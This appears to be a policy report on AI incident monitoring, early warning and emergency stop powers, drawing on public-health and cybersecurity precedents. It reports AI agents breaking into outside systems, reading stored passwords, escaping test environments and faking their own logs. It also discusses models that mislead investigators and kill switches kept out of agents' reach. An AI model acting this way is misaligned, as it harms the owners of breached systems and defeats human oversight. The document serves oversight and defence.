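A rise in reports may only mean that more people are using AI. If reports double while use triples, reports per use fall by a third, so the technology is getting safer per use.

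Whether the rate of reports is rising or falling can depend on how use is measured. Suppose reports of agents breaking into outside systems double in a year, while conversations triple and agent runs grow by half. Reports per conversation fall by a third, but reports per agent run rise by a third. Agent runs are the better measure here, because a conversation without tools can't lead to a break-in.

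Mengesha and colleagues built a classification on this idea. An analyst estimates harm and use in each of two periods, then puts the risk into one of four categories.

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs targeted protection |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating: needs close monitoring | Receding: continue current measures |

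If the evidence is too weak, the risk is "unclassifiable". This result is useful because an authority can learn from it which data to ask for.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell by more than 40%, so the risk counts as mitigating even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

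These figures are uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's published data to the whole industry. After allowing for this, they put the chance that "mitigating" was right at 59% and the chance that the risk was escalating at 10%. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive.

The framework works less well for security risks. When Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, it could not classify either. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and victims rarely report failed attempts, so there is no good count of attempts to use as a denominator. The framework also compares whole periods, so it can miss a sharp rise that ends within a single period. Developers' counts of blocked attacks and agent runs would supply some of the missing data and could be reported as often as every week.

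### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tried to sort risks into phases, much as health agencies do with epidemics. The phases are:

1. No evidence of any incidents
2. Rare incidents
3. Rapid growth without effective controls
4. A steady, high level without effective controls
5. A steady level that controls are holding down
6. Rare incidents with effective controls

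When the researchers' program used the AI Incident Database to assign these phases to self-driving cars, the results matched California's mandatory collision reports barely better than chance. The database, which relies mainly on news stories, recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

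News data could be misleading, as happened with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions fell to almost zero in the state's records, but the wave of news stories made the risk appear to rise in the database. An automatic trigger based on the database might have raised an alarm after Cruise had already taken its cars off the road.

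This is the main reason the researchers prefer expert judgment to an automatic trigger. Someone who follows the industry would know that Cruise had stopped driving. The researchers read the incidents in the database and identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main turning points. But they did this themselves, years later, when the outcomes were known, and didn't test whether an independent panel could have recognised the changes at the time.

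For deepfakes, the researchers had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 but no official count to compare them with. They estimated use from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and adjusted for public interest using Google searches. In the adjusted data, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023. Spotting the rise in March 2022 would have given a valuable early warning, but the analysis used the full series up to 2025, and a program running in 2022 might not have recognised the rise until much later.

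The deepfake case also shows how much the choice of phase depends on judgment. The researchers' six-phase rules put the period since 2022 in the fifth phase, in which controls are working. The researchers overruled this and called the period uncontrolled, because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk structurally. That was reasonable, but other experts could have kept the fifth-phase label, and a government might then have responded differently.

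Combining the two approaches seems best. An authority could require experts to review a risk whenever an automatic alarm goes off, and leave them to judge what the alarm means. The experts would be less likely to overlook a slow rise, and a burst of news stories wouldn't trigger a warning by itself. The authority should also record the experts' judgments so that it can check later how often they were right.

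### What public incident databases can support

Mengesha and colleagues also compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's incident monitor. When they wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The monitor's total is larger partly because of how it counts incidents. Its software groups news articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article published a week later may appear as a separate incident. It also lets through general articles about a trend.

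People choose what goes into the AI Incident Database, which makes its data cleaner but dependent on a small group. 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of the most active contributors submitted less, the number of incidents might appear to fall.

A search of the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States returned 77 matches for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, which left three individual cases, while they estimated that there were 4 million harmful conversations. This shows how little of a widespread problem the databases can capture, although the comparison is a little unfair because a harmful conversation rarely becomes news unless someone is physically hurt.

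An authority can still use these sources to establish a minimum number of incidents, learn how some of them happened, and find the first example of a new kind of incident. They over-represent dramatic, English-language cases that clearly involve AI, so they're poor at capturing quiet data thefts or attacks on small firms abroad. They also can't supply the weekly counts that a cumulative sum needs.

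The databases may be most useful for checking companies' reports. If the press covers a break-in that the developer never reported, the authority can ask the developer about that incident.

### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with past CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak monitoring. The service published its estimates one to two weeks before the CDC released its figures.

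*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes how Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic in the United States. Google recalibrated the model, but in the 2012–13 season it greatly overestimated flu levels and put the peak three weeks late. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) called the large errors mostly avoidable.

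*The Parable of Google Flu* notes that Google Flu Trends at one point predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, according to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*. Random errors would have fallen on both sides of the true figure, so Google should have seen from this pattern that the model needed fixing.

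One explanation is that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. The model also couldn't distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Google's method may have added to the problem, since among 50 million searches, some will match past flu seasons by chance and then stop matching.

Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's reputation as a failure is probably undeserved, partly because the most widely cited criticism followed an unusually bad season. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's slower figures, and regularly recalibrating it, gave much better estimates than either source alone.

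An AI authority could combine fast and slow data in the same way. Suppose a developer's filters raise 50 alerts for every attack that investigators later confirm. If the filters raise 5,000 alerts this week, the authority can immediately estimate that there were about 100 attacks. If, a month later, investigators have confirmed only 50, perhaps because the developer has installed a more sensitive filter, the authority should expect 100 alerts per attack from then on. Without the slower figures, it would keep reporting twice the real number, much as Flu Trends did.

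### Where to set the alarm

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. In the cumulative sum example, suppose week five brings 9 reports. The table shows when each threshold would trigger an alarm, and how often it would trigger a false alarm if reports kept arriving at random at an average of 4 a week.

| Threshold | Alarm raised | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
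| 2 | Week 3 | About 14 weeks |
| 5 | Week 4 | About 67 weeks |
| 8 | Week 5 | About 5 years |

In the earlier example of the customer-service agent, where the number of victims doubled every four days, another week would mean more than three times as many victims. But false alarms add up when an authority watches many risks at once. If it tracked 20 kinds of incident at each of ten developers with a threshold of 5, it would get about three false alarms a week. Real incidents often come in clusters, which would probably make false alarms more frequent.

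Hutwagner and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing their Salmonella program on data from 1993. With the average of past weeks as the baseline, the program found 29 of 38 known outbreaks, and 92 of its 121 flags were false. With the median (the middle value), which was often lower, it found 32 outbreaks, but 178 of its 210 flags were false. That is about 29 more false flags for each extra outbreak found. Hutwagner and colleagues chose the average because they wanted fewer false flags. Some of the flags counted as false may have been real outbreaks that nobody had reported.

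An authority can also set the warning threshold according to how many false alarms it can handle. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a test with reports from vets in which researchers set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 52 weeks. This method makes the workload predictable but ignores how much harm a missed event would do.

To take harm into account, an authority can compare the cost of acting with the benefit. Acting is worthwhile if

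chance that the alarm is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent if it is real

Suppose it costs $10,000 in staff time to ask a developer to check its logs, and catching a real attack early would prevent $1 million in losses. The authority should ask whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1%, even though almost all of these checks will find no attack. Suppose instead that telling 1,000 firms to switch off an agent would cost them $20 million and prevent $40 million in losses if the attack is real. The authority should then tell them only if the chance of a real attack is above 50%.

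## Who issues a warning and what follows from it

An authority's internal alarm protects people only if the authority warns those who can act on it. To do that, it needs the power to issue warnings, a threshold for issuing them, a list of recipients and an action to recommend. If any of these is missing, even an accurate alarm may have no effect. For example, when Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack, the FBI didn't know that OpenAI should be warned.

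| Warning | Who issues it | Threshold | Recipients | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International health emergency | Head of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a joint response | All countries, publicly | Follow WHO's advice, which isn't binding |
| China's colour warnings for cybersecurity | A national office, provinces or ministries, depending on the level | Severity of the incident they expect | Organisations in the area or sector | Take the measures in the notice by its deadline |
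| CISA's ransomware notices | CISA | Credible tip that criminals are inside a network | The organisation concerned, privately | Remove the intruders before they lock or steal files |
| Cryptography warning of December 2026 | NSA | Unpublished | Owners of sensitive government networks, then everyone | Replace older encryption |

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. When health officials learn of an outbreak or a similar event, they ask four questions:

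1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox or SARS, a single case requires notice whatever the answers. The duty to notify applies even if officials don't know the cause and nobody has died.

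A similar test could work for AI. If the third question asked about other companies instead of other countries, OpenAI could have answered yes to at least two questions about the Hugging Face attack, because it was highly unusual and involved accounts on four other services. The 24-hour period starts only after the assessment, but the Regulations also require countries to assess urgent events within 48 hours.

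WHO can also act on unofficial reports, which is how it learned of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a statement by Wuhan's health commission and a post about the cases on a mailing list for disease outbreaks. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, received details of 44 patients on 3 January and published a notice on 5 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but couldn't agree on whether to declare an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases outside China.

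In May 2021, an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's member states found that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing. WHO's delay probably mattered less than the weeks that governments lost after the warning.

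The emergency committee had complained in January that it could only recommend for or against declaring an emergency, and asked for a level in between. A separate review of the Regulations later proposed a lesser alert for events that need urgent action but don't qualify as emergencies. Instead, amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency".

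Countries also have a reason to stay silent. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. AI companies that report incidents similarly risk losing business.

### China's graded warnings

China's 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents has the intermediate warning levels that WHO lacks. The colour of a warning depends on the incident that has happened or that officials expect.

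| Colour | Incident | Who can issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Especially major | The national emergency office, within the Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Orange | Major | A province or ministry, for its own area or sector |
| Yellow | Relatively major | The same |
| Blue | General | The same |

The national office also issues any warning that covers several provinces or sectors. Each notice must give the type of incident, the level, the starting time, the area at risk, the measures to take and the deadline for them. A red warning also requires the authorities concerned to be on duty around the clock and technical teams to be on standby.

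China's Cybersecurity Law provides the legal basis for state monitoring and warning. When the risk of an incident rises, provincial and national authorities can collect information, have experts assess it and warn the public. In a major emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve restrictions on communications in a particular area.

China has added AI to this system in stages. Its revised general emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security, and in September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a guide to grading and handling incidents in generative AI services. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify which model behaviour would justify a red warning.

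In practice, authorities may not use the warning colours. In February 2026, China's industry ministry warned that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could expose people to attacks and data leaks if they configured it badly. The warning was apparently an ordinary security notice, which was probably enough for a problem that users can fix in their settings.

A detailed plan also doesn't help much if people are afraid to raise the alarm. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. Local officials who can issue a warning may also be the ones their superiors would blame for the problem.

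### CISA's ransomware notices

In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a network, lock or steal its files and demand payment. The damage often comes hours or days after the break-in. CISA tries to warn the victim in that time, using tips from security researchers, companies that run internet infrastructure and firms that track criminals. Staff work out which organisation is affected and contact it, or pass the warning to a foreign partner.

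CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reported more than 60 pre-ransomware notifications in the first months of that year, including to energy, healthcare and water organisations. CISA sent more than 1,200 in all of 2023 and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, shared 294 notifications with 27 partner countries. CISA counts more than 2,100 for 2024.

It's harder to know how much damage the notices prevented. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA has sent more than 4,300 notices since late 2022, potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion in losses, or about $2.1 million per notice. But some recipients would have found the intruders themselves, and some intruders would never have locked any files. CISA could get a better estimate by comparing organisations it reached quickly with similar ones it reached too late.

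The programme was also fragile. According to Rankiteo's *CISA’s Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative Faces Disruption After Key Staffer’s Departure* (2025), David Stern was the only CISA employee managing the notices, and he left in December 2025 after refusing a forced transfer to another agency. The 2024 total averages about eight notices per working day. A very small team can evidently run a useful warning service, but the service may stop when one person leaves.

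AI developers could send tips to a service like this. If a developer saw a customer's agent searching a hospital's network, it might not know whom to call, or the hospital might mistake the call for a scam. An agency that already deals with hospitals could pass on the message within hours. It could also have delivered OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach to the right people at Services Australia sooner.

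### The cryptography warnings

In late 2026, AI developers gave the US government advance notice of a cryptographic danger that their own models had uncovered. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments secret. Governments were already replacing some older methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should also withstand future quantum computers.

| Date (2026) | Event |
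|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI separately find weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and tell the US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on a different subject, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards |
| 2 December | NSA urges owners of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch; British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies support the call |
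| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms that the discovery is real and separate from Anthropic's papers |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses |

The companies' joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), describes the weaknesses as mathematical flaws that have always existed. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

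*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but wouldn't name the algorithms. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030.

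NSA told network owners to list the public-key algorithms they use, identify equipment they can't update and move web connections to a newer protocol, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms. NSA suggests that owners use larger versions of established methods until they can upgrade, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

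Most of the conditions for an effective warning were met. NSA is responsible for the security of these networks and knows who owns them. Standards, products and deadlines for the switch were in place before anyone found the new weaknesses. Owners could also replace the encryption without understanding the flaw, so NSA could recommend doing so without describing the attack. Many AI warnings would lack this advantage. If a new prompt injection worked on every agent, firms would have to either switch their agents off or learn what to block.

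The companies also had good reasons to cooperate, since they hadn't caused the flaws and depend on the same encryption as everyone else. So their readiness to report the flaws doesn't show that they would be as quick to report a break-in by their own agents.

Public communication went less well. On the day NSA told its audience to "immediately accelerate", it also said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (NSA). The messages are compatible, because large organisations need years to replace their encryption and should start well before an attack is practical. But many people saw a contradiction, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) described the confusion the next day.

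Anthropic's papers made this worse. Otto linked the NSA advisory to them, and the British agency did not separate the two until the following day. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. Publishing it on 2 December would probably have prevented much of the confusion at little risk, since it gives attackers no technical detail.

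The secrecy may also have been less effective than the government hoped. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda used the list of algorithms in NSA's guidance to infer that the discovery might affect 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used kind of encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same. NSA hasn't confirmed it. Attackers can read the same guidance, so they may have worked out roughly what the discovery affects even though the government withheld the details.

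Soghoian also asks whether NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The agency protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it can have a reason to keep a flaw secret. No public evidence shows that it did so here, but a warning from NIST, which sets the civilian standards and has no such conflict, might have earned more trust. NIST made only a short statement on 3 December, which named no algorithms.

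It's too early to judge whether the warning came in time. That depends on whether organisations finish replacing their encryption before an attacker finds the same weaknesses. Outsiders don't know when the companies found them or how hard they are to exploit. If the two companies found the same flaws independently, others with similar models may be able to find them too. Open-weight models may catch up well before Britain's deadline for its most important systems, which is four years away. New encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded to decrypt later.

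### Warnings across borders

Britain got its information through a decades-old intelligence relationship with the United States. Most governments have no such relationship and presumably learned of the weaknesses from the press. The World Internet Conference found that cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

The United States and China are trying to build a channel without that trust. On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's announcement the next day was almost identical but said "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence defines an incident. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*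 reports that, before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats.

As of 12 November, the United States and China were still developing their direct alert channel for serious incidents involving each country's models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). There's no public sign that either has used it, although they might not announce it if they had.

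A channel is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact. Routine tests of the channel would help. Operators on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so both sides knew that it worked.

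The two governments will also have to decide what to tell each other. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's servers. A warning that listed the servers and the flaw it exploited could help the hospital within hours, but the United States would be admitting that an American company was responsible and revealing something about what its models can do. China might suspect a deliberate attack, and its suspicion would be much stronger if the United States stayed silent and China traced the agent itself. The channel might therefore be most useful for break-ins that the other side is likely to discover anyway.

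### Powers to order a stop

Recipients are free to ignore most of these warnings. An emergency power would let an authority order a developer to switch off a model or stop a test. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have let the attorney general seek a court order over violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under existing law, the governor can declare a state of emergency over "extreme peril" to people or property, and the law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. Nobody has tested whether this power would cover an order to an AI developer.

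Perez notes that a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Transformer's December review of the strongest AI bills describes three broader proposals that would each let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. None of these proposals is law.

The main objection is that words such as "dangerous" and "imminent" give too much discretion to the officials who apply them. An incident in June 2026 partly supports this objection. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to that model and a related one for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

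The government cited a way to get past the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. After Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, customers worldwide got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Outsiders can't tell whether the government was right about the risk. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

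Lawmakers could meet much of this objection without listing every possible danger. US mine safety law lets an inspector order miners out of an area in "imminent danger", which it defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. An AI law could likewise allow an order only where serious harm is likely before the ordinary process could prevent it. Rules like these would limit the power further:

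- The authority has to point to at least two observable facts, such as agents operating on an outside system and the developer being unable to stop them.
- It uses the narrowest order that works, such as cutting off a model's internet access before withdrawing the whole model.
- The order expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.
- The authority publishes its reasons afterwards, leaving out details that would help attackers.

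Under these limits, officials may waste time proving that they meet the conditions, and a fixed list of facts could fail to cover a new kind of danger. Letting a judge approve an order shortly after it takes effect would reduce the delay while keeping a check on abuse.

Legal power also achieves little if nobody can carry out the order. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where agents were involved, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, not the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the Hugging Face attack is consistent with the finding, since the victim couldn't stop the agents at their source. Perez therefore wants a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could do so, as well as emergency authority over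 the infrastructure that agents run on.

### Warning too late, too often or too publicly

Officials who wait for certainty can miss the time when a warning would help most. They may wait anyway, because people notice a false alarm but rarely learn how much harm an earlier warning would have prevented. Officials can instead send an early notice that is clearly provisional and asks only for easy steps. In the example of the customer-service agent, the authority could ask firms on the first day to save their logs and watch for unusual account requests, and ask them to switch the agent off only after the authority had confirmed the attack.

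Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Vague warnings are also hard to act on. From 2002 to 2011, the US government rated the risk of terrorism on a five-colour scale, and the rating never fell below yellow, the middle level. Most people had nothing different to do when the colour changed, and the government eventually replaced the scale. China reduces the risk of vague warnings by requiring each notice to include measures and a deadline.

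A public warning reaches people whom the authority doesn't know about, but it also reaches attackers. Private notices don't stay private for long if they go to many recipients. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a notice, the chance that at least one will leak it is about 22% with 50 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. An authority should therefore assume that attackers will soon see anything it sends to a whole industry.

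Private warnings can also be unfair. Companies that hear first can protect themselves first, and their staff could profit from trading on the news. Researchers who don't receive the warning can't check whether the government is exaggerating or understating the danger.

If a flaw can be fixed, an authority can avoid much of this by warning in stages. It can first warn the few companies able to fix the flaw, then tell everyone else what to install once the fix is ready, and publish the details after most of them have installed it. Security researchers already do something similar, often giving a software maker 90 days before they publish. The authority should shorten the wait if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims from protecting themselves.

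## What continuous monitoring cannot see or do

An authority with good data and clear powers to warn would still miss some uses of AI entirely, and would hear about others too late to stop them. The table gives a rough judgement of how far new laws, better technology or more money could close each gap.

| Gap | More money | New law | Better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on private computers | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
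| Contracts against keeping data | Little effect | Could close most of it | Helps |
| Models used only inside a developer | Helps | Could close most of it | Helps a little |
| Providers abroad | Little effect | Needs other governments | Little effect |
| Agents faster than reports | Little effect | Helps | Could close most of it |
| Reliance on companies' own monitors | Helps | Helps | Not yet |
| Too few staff | Could close most of it | Helps | Helps a little |

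### Open-weight models on private computers

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no log to search or report. The self-spreading software that researchers in Toronto demonstrated in June 2026 ran on such models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* adds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's site. Security researchers reported that escape, but a private user wouldn't have to report a similar one.

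Matias and Zhang wrote their October 2026 memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such a threshold can't account for agents. A small firm can build a capable agent on an existing model without training anything, and by early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and would collect incident reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that host, adapt and use a model.

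Logging would help authorities monitor businesses, many of which run open-weight models on rented servers where someone can keep records, but not a criminal who runs a model at home. A ban on releasing weights wouldn't recall the copies people already have or bind developers in other countries.

An authority can pay for some indirect evidence. It can test each new open-weight model when it comes out, as NIST did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and set up decoy servers that record how attackers' agents behave. It would learn what the models can do and see a few of the attacks, but it still wouldn't know how many attacks there were.

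Monitoring closed models probably also helps against attacks that use open-weight models. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, an attack that first becomes possible with a closed model in January should be possible with an open-weight model in about July, when no developer would log it. In the meantime, the closed model's developer may record people attempting the attack, and an authority that saw those records would have a few months to prepare.

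### Gaps that a law could mostly close

Under a zero-retention contract, a developer can screen a conversation as it happens but can't search it later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records of its own training and tests. If a customer's agent had caused the same kind of breach, OpenAI might have deleted the log under its 30-day policy before anyone looked, and if the customer had a zero-retention contract, there would have been no log to search.

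Hospitals and law firms have good reasons for these contracts, so banning them outright would cause problems. A law could instead require the customer to keep a minimal record of which tools an agent used and when, without the text of any conversation. That record would help an investigator trace a break-in by an agent, but it would not reveal a conversation in which a person planned one.

For models that only a developer's own staff use, records exist but outsiders rarely see them. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*. During those weeks, no customers can notice a fault. IAPS proposes a single reporting standard for internal use that would work for California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. New York may go further with a proposal, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would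 expand AI oversight* (2026), that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit companies' computing resources.

Law is less effective against providers abroad. The EU's AI Act covers them if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but a company with no staff or property in the EU could ignore a fine. If the Commission ordered it to withdraw an open-weight model, people could keep using copies they already had.

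Only agreements between governments would change this. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would have little to monitor without American or Chinese companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

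### Agents act in minutes

On 19 July, the agents in OpenAI's tests began reading the company's stored passwords 2 hours and 40 minutes after an alert. Few legal deadlines are that short. The table shows how many actions an agent could take within each time limit if it took one every ten seconds.

| Time limit | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes: OpenAI's own limit for ruling out a severe alert | 180 |
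| 1 hour: China's limit for critical infrastructure | 360 |
| 24 hours: EU Cyber Resilience Act | 8,640 |
| 72 hours: New York's RAISE Act | 25,920 |
| 15 days: California's SB 53 | 129,600 |

Legal reporting periods generally start when the company discovers the incident, and the agent may have finished its attack long before then. Shorter deadlines wouldn't fix this. Even if a company told the authority within a minute, officials would have to understand the report, find the right person and persuade them to act, whereas the company can cut the agent off itself. For an attack in progress, an automatic shut-off by whoever runs the agent matters more than a notice to a regulator. The notice is still useful to other companies with the same flaw.

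Stock exchanges have worked this way for years. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes. Regulators approved the rule in advance, so the exchanges don't have to consult them first. A law on AI could similarly require that an agent in a closed test lose its network access as soon as it contacts any address outside the test.

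A false alarm in a test wastes a little time and computing power. During live use it could be expensive or even dangerous, for example if a hospital's agent stopped halfway through changing a patient's prescription. An attacker could also trigger the shut-off on purpose. It would be better for a live service to suspend only the agent's riskiest powers, such as making payments, until a person has checked the alarm.

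Johnson reports that US agencies want AI companies to adopt "shut down policies" and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Requiring executives to approve a restart is sensible, but if they must also approve every pause, the agent will keep running until they do. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

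Automatic and human-controlled switches do different jobs. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025), an article on network reliability, recommends a human-controlled switch, along with standards for backup capacity and recovery. A person may spot a danger that nobody programmed the monitor to recognise, but may also be asleep when it happens. Either switch has to be out of the agent's reach, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own logs. Neither switch helps against criminals who run their own agents, because the criminals won't install one, so the target has to block those agents automatically.

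### Dependence on the company's own monitors

For most incidents, the company builds the monitor, decides what counts as an alert and interprets the result, often with its own AI. Each step loses some incidents:

share of incidents the authority hears about = share monitored × share flagged × share judged serious × share reported

Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, its software flags 80% of the incidents in that activity, staff correctly judge 70% of those to be serious, and the company reports 90% of those. The authority would hear about only about 45% of incidents, although no single step loses more than 30% of them. OpenAI has had trouble with at least two of these steps. It wasn't monitoring part of its internal agent traffic, and in June its staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue.

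An authority could set minimum standards for the first two steps and check them with staged attacks. US agencies also recommend independent auditors and monitoring tools from outside the company. Critics cited by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about ordinary break-ins but probably less about how a model reasons, so a serious investigation may need both kinds of expertise.

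Even with better access, officials could still be misled by models and companies. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An official with every log would face the same difficulty as the company's own staff. The safest evidence is therefore records the model can't rewrite, such as another company's server records. Companies can also mislead regulators, as with the coal plants whose pollution readings disagreed with satellite data.

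### Staff and budgets

| Authority | Resources | Main load |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them on AI safety | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| EU national authorities | 8 of 27 countries had named a contact point by March 2026 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| US testing centre, CAISSI | $10 million a year | Testing frontier models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Testing and research on advanced models |
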